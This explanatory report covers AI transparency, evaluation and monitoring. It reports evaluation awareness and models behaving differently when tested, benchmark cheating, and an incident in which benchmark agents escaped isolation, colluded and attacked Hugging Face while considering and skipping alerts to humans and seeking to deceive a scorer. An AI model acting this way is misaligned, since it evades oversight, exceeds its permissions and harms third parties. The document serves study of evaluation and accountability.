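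If Pachocki's figure is right, extra depth is probably not the main reason for the jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes, though a small increase in depth could have a large effect on some problems. Outsiders can't check either claim without details of the architecture. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might loop more. Studies suggest that looping can achieve the same performance with 50% to 90% less computing power.

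### Disclosure and architectures built for monitoring

The Astra case supports the call for disclosure but also shows its limits. Outsiders know about the decline because OpenAI published it. Davies and Bearman hope publication will make developers reluctant to let monitorability fall and assure each of them that its competitors are carrying the same burden. Yet OpenAI reported a substantial decline, drew wide criticism and released the model anyway. Google DeepMind also reported that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its reasoning remained legible. Shah and Dragan, whose proposal Davies and Bearman describe, would go further by requiring developers to show that any move away from written reasoning doesn't reduce monitorability. The published results would then have consequences, but there would first have to be agreement on the tests.

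Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, propose relying less on a model's written reasoning. They start from mixture-of-experts models, which are already common. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many specialised parts, called experts. In ordinary training, the experts specialise in whatever way is useful, and few have a clear meaning. Watts and Sokol would assign the specialities in advance.

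In their design, a general "commander" module reads the input, plans, and sends the work to a general module or to specialist modules for subjects such as virology or hacking. A final module turns the result into text. During training, developers would label the data by subject, direct each subject to its own module, and limit what the other modules can learn about it. A monitor would then check which modules the system uses instead of reading its reasoning. Use of the virology module alone might be innocent, since vaccine researchers need virology too. Watts and Sokol expect the clearest warning sign to be use of a dangerous subject's module together with parts that specialise in deception or long-term planning. The system could respond by switching off the module or asking a person for permission.

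This signal is attractive because a model could not easily hide it without losing the ability it needs. Reading the routing also takes little compute, whereas having a language model read every chain of thought can add as much as 20% to the cost of running the system. Developers are more likely to leave a monitor switched on if it adds little to that cost.

Watts and Sokol haven't built the model. They list experiments that would test it, and they acknowledge that knowledge may leak into the wrong modules, that the separation may reduce performance, and that developers may have to build it in from the start. Deception looks especially hard to isolate, because a model also needs knowledge of it to summarise a novel or warn a customer about fraud. Even if the separation works, the routing shows only which abilities a model is using. It might show that the bank's model had used a fraud-detection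 module on our applicant, but not what in her application the model had treated as a sign of fraud.

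## What makes a system possible to evaluate?

To decide whether to keep using the loan system, the bank's risk managers need evidence about many decisions, not just an explanation of one refusal. That evidence must be collected in a way that supports conclusions about future decisions. Srivastava and Sah list six properties it should have.

| Property | What it requires | In the loan system |
|---|---|---|
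| Observability | People can see the outcomes that matter | Records of repayments and appeals as well as refusals |
| Attributability | People can separate the system's effect from other causes | A comparison group, so that a stronger economy doesn't look like a better model |
| Intervenability | People can change the system to test it or stop a failure | An adjustable cut-off score and a way back to last month's version |
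| Verifiability | An outsider can inspect the evidence and repeat the analysis | Stored inputs and a written method |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches how often people turn out to be right | A record of past forecasts and their results |
| Temporal validity | The evidence still applies | New tests after retraining or a recession |

Srivastava and Sah think that current practice neglects calibration and temporal validity most. They imagine two organisations that each report 95% confidence that their AI system is operating safely. At one, such statements are right about 95% of the time, and at the other only 65%. Nobody can tell the two reports apart without a record of past judgements. Out of 20 judgements, the well-calibrated organisation would get about 19 right and the overconfident one about 13. A bank that approves two models a year would need ten years to collect 20 judgements,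 so it has to check its calibration on smaller and more frequent forecasts, such as next month's default rate.

Evidence also ages. As an illustration, Srivastava and Sah let confidence in a decision decline exponentially after an evaluation at time t₀:

Conf(D | E(t)) ≈ Conf₀ × e^(−λ(t − t₀))

Conf₀ is the initial confidence and λ is the rate of decline. Suppose the bank starts at 0.95, requires at least 0.90, and λ is 0.01 per month. It has to renew its evidence after about 5.4 months (ln(0.95/0.90)/0.01). If λ is 0.05, it has about one month. Nobody has measured λ for a loan model, and Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that evidence often loses its value suddenly, for instance when the law changes. Confidence also falls toward zero in their formula, although they argue that it should fall only to the level it would have with no evidence. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the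 formula, is that an organisation should repeat its tests as often as its system and users change, rather than simply once a year.

### Two hospitals and a threshold

The two hospitals with the same diagnostic model and the same 94% accuracy show what these properties add. The first hospital introduced the model in random order, so it can measure the model's effect. If its doctors are right in 91% of cases without the model, the model adds about 3 percentage points. If they are right in 96% without it, the model makes diagnosis worse and the hospital should withdraw it. The second hospital can't tell from its 94% accuracy whether the model helps or harms. Its clinicians also chose when to use the model, and if they used it mainly for easy cases, 94% overstates how accurate it would be on the rest.

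The first hospital cannot defend its decision to deploy the model unless the model does better in the comparison. The hospital could also use its override records to check whether clinicians were right to disagree with the model, and outside reviewers could check the analysis using the data it kept.

Srivastava and Sah don't specify how to combine the six properties, and require only that improving a property never lowers the result. Under this rule, if a system scores 0.9 on all six, one organisation could take the lowest score and report 0.9, while another could multiply the scores and report 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The confidence score is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested whether organisations that use the framework make better decisions.

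The rule can also leave a decision unresolved. The second hospital already uses the model, and it may lack the evidence to justify either continuing or stopping. Srivastava and Sah suggest deferring such a decision or adding safeguards, but the hospital can't defer it, because each day it either uses the model or doesn't. It needs a default, which the framework doesn't supply.

Requiring the threshold to be set beforehand is still useful without an exact confidence score. The bank could decide before a trial that it will withdraw the model if more than 8% of a random sample of refused applicants would have repaid every instalment on time. If it chooses the limit after seeing a result of 11%, it will be tempted to choose 12% so that it can keep the model.

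### Audits and assurance cases

Auditability is a related but narrower idea. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as the capacity of a system to be independently assessed against predefined legal, ethical or technical standards. A system can be auditable without being explainable, although explanations help the auditor. An auditor needs a standard, but there may be none for the hospital's question of whether the model improves on the hospital's own doctors. A loan system could pass an audit of its documentation even if the bank didn't know how many good applicants it had turned away.

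Verma and colleagues blame much of the difficulty of auditing on poor records. Developers often work on several projects at once and regard documentation as optional. Companies also rarely publish the results of their internal audits, which is one reason outsiders don't find them credible.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish assurance from auditing. Assurance examines how a system was built as well as what it does, continues throughout the system's life, and aims to improve it. They tried their assurance process on a document-tagging tool in a large company and a tool that allocates housing assistance for a public agency. The process identified problems specific to each system, but they ran both trials themselves and describe the evidence as early.

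An assurance case is something more specific, a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Safety engineers divide a main claim into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. For the shop's refund agent, the main claim might be that it almost never pays more or less than the policy allows. This could rest on three smaller claims:

- The agent reads only the current policy. The evidence is a test in which the document store blocked every expired version.
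- It calculates refunds correctly. The evidence is a set of results on past orders.
- The payment tool rejects any sum above the purchase price. The evidence is a test of the tool's code.

A critic can attack a specific link in this argument, for instance by pointing out that none of the past orders included a discount. The structure also shows which claims fail when evidence becomes outdated, which Srivastava and Sah's undefined function can't do.

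They regard assurance cases as their framework's closest predecessor, but say theirs also covers whether a system is worth its cost, puts more weight on evidence going out of date, and is meant for systems that keep changing. These are mostly differences of emphasis. The most practical way to combine the two would probably be to add a model version and an expiry date to every piece of evidence in an assurance case.

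### Building a system that others can test

A test result applies to the version of the model that was tested. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice. Companies that resell access to models may also serve versions with different numerical precision under the same name. A bank that buys a model should therefore ask for a fixed version, notice of any change, and access to the old version for long enough to compare the two.

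The evaluators also have to control everything else that affects the result. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes TRACE, a software framework for auditing agents. TRACE fixes the version of the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, instructions and memory. It starts every run in a fresh workspace, can return the same stored search results each time, and records both the model requested and the model the provider reports using. It can also run the test conditions in random order, so that an unannounced change to the model is less likely to affect only one condition.

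Because an agent's behaviour varies, evaluators must repeat each task. One common score, written pass^k, measures how reliably an agent succeeds. If it succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimated chance that k runs would all succeed is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If the refund agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, pass^5 is 56/252, or about 22%. An average success rate of 80% sounds acceptable until the shop considers that it will face the same task every day.

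The test environment should resemble real use. Testing a system that handles refunds, for example, requires a dummy payment tool that sometimes responds slowly or rejects a card, and simulated customers who argue. Stored search results make runs easier to compare but less realistic, because the web changes. A careful evaluator would use controlled runs to find what causes a result, then check the findings in a limited trial with real customers.

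Evaluators also need ways to intervene. They should be able to submit hypothetical loan applications without creating real loans, change one input at a time, and switch off individual tools. Evaluators can do little of this if the vendor offers only a web page that displays a decision. Finally, the operator has to keep a record of outcomes and link each one to the model version and any human override. For the bank, this includes the repayment records of applicants it approved at random even though the model would have refused them.

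### Leaked answers and broken tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmark scores to support claims about how well a model will work, but a score may be wrong even as a measure of how well the model does the benchmark's tasks.

One cause is contamination, meaning that the model had access to the answers. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used language models to search the logs. In eight cases on one benchmark, an agent found the published answers online instead of solving the task. The official code for another benchmark, which simulates airline customer service, gave an agent examples from the test itself. The researchers noticed this only after paying for the runs, and they discarded the results.

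Contamination doesn't always change a score much. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 corrects a score on BrowseComp, which tests how well a system finds obscure facts online. A better detection method flagged 11 suspicious solutions from a group of cooperating agents. With the leaked answers blocked, the agents still solved 8 of the 11 problems, and the corrected score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic had to search the logs to learn that the effect was small.

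Broken tasks can do more damage to an evaluation. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the τ-Bench Airline benchmark. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones, and checked the suspicious ones by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the policy given to the agent. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

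When the researchers removed the broken tasks, the average pass^5 score of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the removed tasks. The higher score is probably closer to the truth, but it may be slightly too high because the researchers started their search with tasks that agents failed. This made them more likely to find correct work marked wrong than wrong work marked correct.

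### What logs add to a score

Even a correct score can hide differences that matter to a customer. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a benchmark can give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that publishes a user's card details. In their runs, some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card.

The τ-Bench logs show how such a difference affects the choice of model. Kirgis and colleagues selected 13 sound tasks in which a simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy, and counted how often the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. A shop that chose its refund agent by score alone would miss this difference.

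Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with one specific question, checking that the logs contain everything needed to answer it, and comparing the automatic labels with human ones on fresh logs. Very low scores on the TRAIL dataset suggest that language models may be unreliable evaluators of logs, but checking whether an agent gave an unauthorised refund is much easier than finding every error in a trace. The later survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) still lists whether logs contain enough evidence among the field's open problems.

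It is also hard to identify causes from logs alone. Hagar used TRACE to test whether an agent's memory of a user affects the sources it cites about the 2026 American midterm elections. He gave six models five questions, each with ten fixed search results, under ten memory conditions. One condition had no memory, and another recorded only that the user kept a houseplant. He ran each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs.

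A note that the user liked a particular publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. The houseplant had no detectable effect. For GPT-6 Astra, a right-leaning publisher appeared among the first three citations in 24% of answers without the note and 78% with it. A log of one answer might show the note followed by the citation, but the model might have cited that publisher anyway. The formula that Bürger and colleagues used for the thyroid diagnoses implies that the note influenced at least 69% of the answers that had the note and cited the publisher among the first three.

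Another note recorded that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With this note, the share of answers citing an article with false or conspiratorial claims rose by 6.3 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 5.5 cited such articles in 54% of answers, up from 24%, while the three OpenAI models never did. Citing an article doesn't necessarily mean endorsing it, and Hagar's simple harness doesn't reproduce any commercial product. But reporting only an average over all six models would have hidden these differences between models, which a buyer needs to know about.

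### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make a result misleading even if the tasks are sound and the answers are secret. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. Researchers can find stated awareness by reading the chain of thought. They need tools that read the model's internal activity to find unstated awareness, and they have to compare the model's behaviour with and without awareness to measure its effect.

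Published rates of evaluation awareness differ enormously. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a safety test with similar real coding work across six OpenAI models. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, cites figures for spoken and unspoken awareness in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figure for the later Claude Mythos 5.2.

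| Model | What researchers counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six OpenAI models | Reasoning mentions a test, during a test | 57.0–83.7% | Infobae |
| The same six models | Reasoning mentions a test, during real use | 4.6–23.5% | Infobae |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spoken awareness | 0.8% | Apollo Research |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unspoken awareness | 6.5% | Apollo Research |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs of awareness linked to a choice the model made | 43% | cheema |

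These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the tests and definitions differ. In an experiment on hints about users' preferences, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found spoken awareness below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Comparisons by one developer on one measure are more informative. Anthropic reports 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. It also found much more spoken awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that an outside evaluator also observed spoken awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

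A model's awareness that it is being tested matters to an evaluator only if it changes what the model does. The clearest evidence that it can do so is from Apollo Research's work with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from o3's reasoning, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model therefore behaved better in the tests than it would have if it had not suspected it was being tested.

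The six OpenAI models showed the opposite bias. The test measured whether they respected warnings, and they did so less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their beliefs about the test seem to explain part of this gap. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they guessed its true purpose, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen matched the tests only approximately to real cases. A model might also behave worse in a test because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026).

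Other studies found small effects. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that spoken awareness had a limited effect on behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, it reported modest increases in some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic also offered the innocent explanation that the model may consider whether a request is a test as part of recognising misuse, and would do the same in real use. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic again describes only modest effects.

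However, results from older models may not hold for newer ones. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a coding task that tempts models to cheat, run with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. The work took a few days and covers only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the result holds more widely, a buyer could learn little about Fable 5.2 from a low rate of cheating in an obvious test.

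Evaluators can't correct for the bias by a fixed amount, because its size and direction vary. This is why cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing how often Mythos 5.2 recognised tests but little about what difference this made. A high rate of test recognition can be enough to prevent an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

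More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but evaluators need to update them regularly. OpenAI warns that models can recognise even simulations based on real conversations if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers, and that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's view that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. Developers can also suppress awareness directly. In a post on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Hua describes how Anthropic altered the model's internal signals so that it mentioned being tested less often. A model that mentions tests less often may still recognise them, so evaluators also need to compare test results with behaviour in real use.

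### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The access a developer grants strongly affects what an evaluator can establish. The experiment on o3, for example, required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary customers don't have permission to do.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit inputs and read outputs | How often a behaviour occurs on the tested inputs; that a particular failure is possible |
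| Grey-box | Also see some intermediate information, such as word probabilities or the raw chain of thought | How close the model was to another answer; whether it wrote that it was being tested |
| White-box | Also inspect and alter the model's internal signals or weights | Whether awareness is present but unspoken; whether behaviour changes when someone suppresses it |

The boundary between grey-box and white-box access isn't fixed. Apollo Research treats the raw chain of thought as part of the deeper access it wants for outside evaluators. It also asks for permission to retrain models, access to their internal signals, and access to versions with fewer safety restrictions, which may reveal tendencies that safety training suppressed but did not remove.

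Black-box access is enough for many purposes, such as checking the bank's refusal letters. It gives much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive, since a deceptive model that recognised the test could give the same outputs as an honest one. White-box access doesn't settle the question either, because researchers can interpret only part of what happens inside a large model. The main advantage of white-box access is that evaluators can change something inside the model and observe the effect.

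Developers have reasons to resist giving evaluators access. The weights are valuable, and anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. Competitors could also learn from the raw reasoning. Apollo Research proposes that evaluators do sensitive work in isolated, protected environments, but leaves the technical details to future research. For logs, Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing private details and letting only approved evaluators see them, which would also keep benchmark answers from leaking into training data.

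Apollo Research also proposes that outside evaluators receive the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it or that an alternative works as well. Apollo evaluates models for developers, so it would benefit from this rule. The proposal is still reasonable where a developer has used internal tests to support a public claim, because outsiders can't check the claim without similar tools. A developer could also protect its secrets by running an outsider's test code itself and returning only the results, but the evaluator would then have to trust the developer's account of what it ran.

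### Who can evaluate independently?

Anyone with enough money can run black-box tests on a publicly available model. Developers decide who can test a model before release and who can examine more than its outputs. Apollo Research reports that it works with all frontier developers on pre-release tests, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also test unreleased models. Much of this access is voluntary, so an evaluator may hesitate to publish findings that could lead a developer to deny it access in future.

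In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for independence. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods and publish their conclusions without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. They must be able to run and repeat the tests themselves, and they need funding and access stable enough to continue their work.

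One study examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes, and found that few met all three conditions. In a 2025 exercise on agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the records don't show it running any models. Across the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computers, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and the study relies on public documents, so it may miss unrecorded work.

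The dependence also affects well-resourced researchers. Kapoor and colleagues, most of them at American universities, thank OpenAI for credits to run its models. Adan and colleagues would count such credits as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. The acknowledgement doesn't show that the credits influenced the findings, and Kapoor's team published its logs so that others could check the work. Hagar also published his software, search results and page texts, but repeating his experiment in two years will require OpenAI and Anthropic to keep the same six models available.

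## What must transparency achieve when the system acts on its own?

Evaluators test an agent under conditions they control. In use, the agent decides what to read, which tools to call and when to stop, and the people responsible for it often learn what it did only afterwards. They need to notice problems while they can still stop them, and to have records that will later show who should put things right.

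### What autonomy changes

Suppose the bank's loan agent queries six credit bureaus about our applicant, in a country where each query slightly lowers a person's credit score. It then refuses her because her score is below the bank's limit. That explanation is true, but it omits that the agent's own queries pushed her score below the limit. Each query may have looked reasonable by itself, so to understand the refusal she needs an explanation of the agent's whole course of action.

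Harm can also occur before anyone reads the record. If a fault makes the shop's refund agent issue 200 wrong refunds an hour from six in the evening, a manager who reads the traces at eight the next morning may learn exactly what went wrong, but the agent will already have paid out 2,800 wrong refunds.

Several agents and organisations may share one task. The applicant might use her own agent to collect her payslips, and the bank's agent might pass them to a fraud-checking company, which uses an agent too. Each organisation records only its own part. If a figure on a payslip changes along the way, someone has to compare all three records to find out where, and that may be nobody's job.

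An agent that can write files and run commands may also be able to change the record of what it did. For example, an agent told to free up disk space might delete its own logs because they are large, without intending to deceive anyone.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) assesses three measures for finding out where, why, how and by whom agents are used. The paper assumes that most agents run through a deployer, a company that operates the system and offers it to users. The deployer can already see an agent's inputs and outputs, so it is well placed to apply all three measures.

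| Measure | What it records | Who holds or sees it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | That an agent is involved, and possibly which one and who is behind it | The people, websites and companies that deal with the agent | May reveal who the user is and what they want |
| Real-time monitoring | Broken rules and unusual behaviour, as they occur | Deployers and providers of tools | Lets these companies watch and block what users do |
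| Activity log | Inputs, outputs, tool calls and changes to memory | Deployers and providers of tools, each for their own part | Creates a detailed store of personal information |

An identifier can be a watermark on an image or an extra line in a web request. It may show only that an agent was involved, or it may point to a particular agent. Chan and colleagues suggest linking it to an "agent card", which would list the underlying model's test results and past incidents, the agent's goals and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. If someone reported an agent for running a financial scam, a regulator could use the identifier on the transactions to find the card and ask the deployer to shut the agent down. A website could also refuse requests from agents that don't meet its security standards. But malicious users can often remove a watermark, and an identifier for a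 particular agent may need cryptographic protection so that others can't copy it.

Real-time monitoring has to be largely automatic because agents act too fast for people to follow. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools. It would not have caught the six credit queries unless someone had already set a limit on queries. A monitor can also combine information about many agents, which helps detect behavior that may be harmless in one agent but could crash a market if thousands did it, such as moving money quickly. Monitoring doesn't require a stored record, just as a messaging service can delete an abusive message without keeping the conversation. Some cloud companies already offered business customers monitoring without stored records in 2024.

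Activity logs are for investigating incidents after they happen. The deployer's log shows how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, and the tool provider's log shows what the agent did to the tool. Logs may have to be kept long after an agent has finished, because some harm appears only later. If one agent took over another's memory and goals, investigators may also have to combine their logs.

If an agent handles a person's letters, bank account and medical appointments, a full log of its work records much of that person's private life. The deployer holds such logs for all its users, and Chan and colleagues warn that deployers or governments could use them for surveillance. They recommend collecting more information only where the risk is higher, and limiting how much of it each party can see. A regulator might normally receive only totals, and see a named user's records only after showing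 a compelling need. Data trusts, in which users' representatives decide who gets access, would take some control over the logs away from the deployer.

People who download a model and run it on their own computers have no deployer to apply these measures. Chan and colleagues consider asking cloud companies to watch for very large deployments, which use noticeable amounts of computing power. This would miss small deployments and give the cloud companies more influence. The paper presents its measures as options and doesn't call for adopting them immediately.

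By late 2026, companies had put parts of all three into practice. They log agents at very large scale, and OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra's external tool use. Identifiers exist mostly in simple forms. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests so websites can verify that they came from OpenAI's service. The signature doesn't show whom the agent is working for or what it has permission to do, so it provides much less information than an agent card would.

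### What accountability requires of an agent

Identifiers and logs help people find out who did what. Accountability adds an obligation to answer for what was done. The term is hard to define, and *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review that counted 113 conceptions of it in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations. In most conceptions, one party (the accountor) owes another (the accountee) an account of its conduct in some area, and the accountee can impose consequences.

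Cranefield and Oren divide this process into three phases, following Schillemans, who studies public administration. In the information phase, the loan agent would report its six queries to a risk manager. In the debating phase, the manager would ask why two queries weren't enough, and the agent would have to justify itself. In the judgment phase, she would decide what to do, such as order a new decision, compensate the applicant or limit the agent to two queries in future.

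Researchers usually treat AI systems as things for which people are accountable. Cranefield and Oren ask what an agent would need to take part in accountability itself. It would have to know to whom it owes an account and about what, and decide what information to preserve before anyone asks for it. The loan agent, for instance, would have to save the applicant's score before each query because it couldn't recover the earlier scores afterwards. It should also be able to demand an account from another agent, such as the fraud checker, and change its own plans in response. The paper sets out a research agenda, not a working system.

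The organisation that runs the agent has to provide the rest. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists traceable tool use, tamper-evident logs, versioned policies, documented changes to memory, ways for people to override the agent, and clear boundaries of responsibility.

It is less clear what a sanction would mean for software. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals it is accountable for, to avoid sanctions. An agent built on a language model may not weigh sanctions this way, and it has no money of its own to compensate anyone. The bank therefore has to remain accountable for what its agent does.

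*Towards Trusting Autonomous Systems* (Winikoff, 2017) gives three prerequisites for trusting an autonomous system. The first is recourse, a social framework through which people can get redress if the system's decisions harm them. The others are explanation, the system's ability to show why it made a decision, and verification, checking that it behaves as it should. Explanation and verification correspond roughly to explainability and evaluability, but recourse depends on the people and institutions around the system. Even if the refund agent keeps perfect records and explains itself clearly, the customer will get the missing £30 only if someone at the shop can hear the complaint and pay.

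### A log that reveals later changes

A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent anyone, including the agent, from changing a record, but it makes later changes detectable. Each entry stores a hash computed from the previous entry's hash and the new event:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new event, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. Each hash depends on the one before it, so the latest hash depends on all the events so far. The operator regularly copies the latest hash to a place where the agent can't change it, such as another organisation's server.

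A toy hash function shows how this works. It starts from 0 and, for each event, multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds a number that stands for the event, and keeps the last three digits. The events come from the refund agent, which read version 3 of the returns policy when it should have read version 4.

| Entry | Event | Original hash | Hash if someone changes entry 1 to "version 4" |
|---|---|---|---|
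| 1 | Reads policy version 3 | 31 × 0 + 3 = 3 | 31 × 0 + 4 = 4 |
| 2 | Calculates a refund of £90 | 31 × 3 + 90 = 183 | 31 × 4 + 90 = 214 |
| 3 | Pays £90 | 31 × 183 + 90 = 5,763, so 763 | 31 × 214 + 90 = 6,724, so 724 |

Suppose someone edits entry 1 to hide the mistake. If they change only the event, it no longer matches its stored hash, 3. If they recompute all three hashes, the log is consistent again, but it now ends in 724, while the copy kept outside the log is still 763. The copy also reveals a deletion, because a log without entry 3 would end in 183.

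With the toy function, anyone could find other events that lead to 763, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with the hash functions that real systems use. The outside copy still protects only the events that came before it. If the shop copies the hash once an hour, someone could rewrite up to an hour of recent events without detection.

The method can't detect an entry that was false when the agent wrote it. If the agent pays £90 but logs a payment of £120, the third hash is 793, the shop copies 793 to the outside server, and every later check succeeds. If the agent never logs the payment, the last hash in both the log and the copy is 183. To discover either fault, the shop needs a second record that the agent doesn't control, such as the payment company's, which would show that £90 left the account.

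### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some of them discovered they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used.

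According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's own analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, which works out to about one every 12 seconds.

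OpenAI's monitoring didn't alert the researchers who were running the test. Forlini (2026) gives the sequence of events in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and tool use.

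Identifiers might have shortened the delay, but only if OpenAI had attached them automatically to all outgoing traffic. Agents using stolen credentials were unlikely to identify themselves, and they had found their own routes to the internet. The logs were the remaining way to detect the attack, but nobody read them in time to stop it.

### What the investigators could establish

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examined the logs at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and from a copy of the messages. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

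With this material they could reconstruct how the agents found one another, divided up the work and came to attack Hugging Face. METR found that most of the agents joined the attack to learn how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the benchmark's solutions, as early reports had stated. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

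This explanation is less certain than the sequence of events. An AI tool sorted the stated motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%, but METR considers many of these cases ambiguous. The motives also come from the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out causes.

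Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but took part anyway. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did. Expecting a check on their methods didn't make the agents behave better either, and they looked for ways to deceive it. Making agents expect to be held accountable may therefore not be enough to control them.

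The two sets of records were most useful together. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the message board. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of a few percentage points, but they couldn't have made the estimate without the messages. Hugging Face independently reported that it had cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which matched the transcripts.

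### What was missing or redacted

Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, some ended early, and some were inaccurate in places. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. The agents had also exchanged some messages by other routes.

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of a run but not for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. They compared 20 of their estimated times with exact times from OpenAI. These estimates were correct to within seconds for actions the investigators could match to other evidence, and to within a few minutes for the rest. Some estimates near the beginning or end of a transcript may still be wrong by hours. Ordinary trace spans with a timestamp on every step would have made this work unnecessary.

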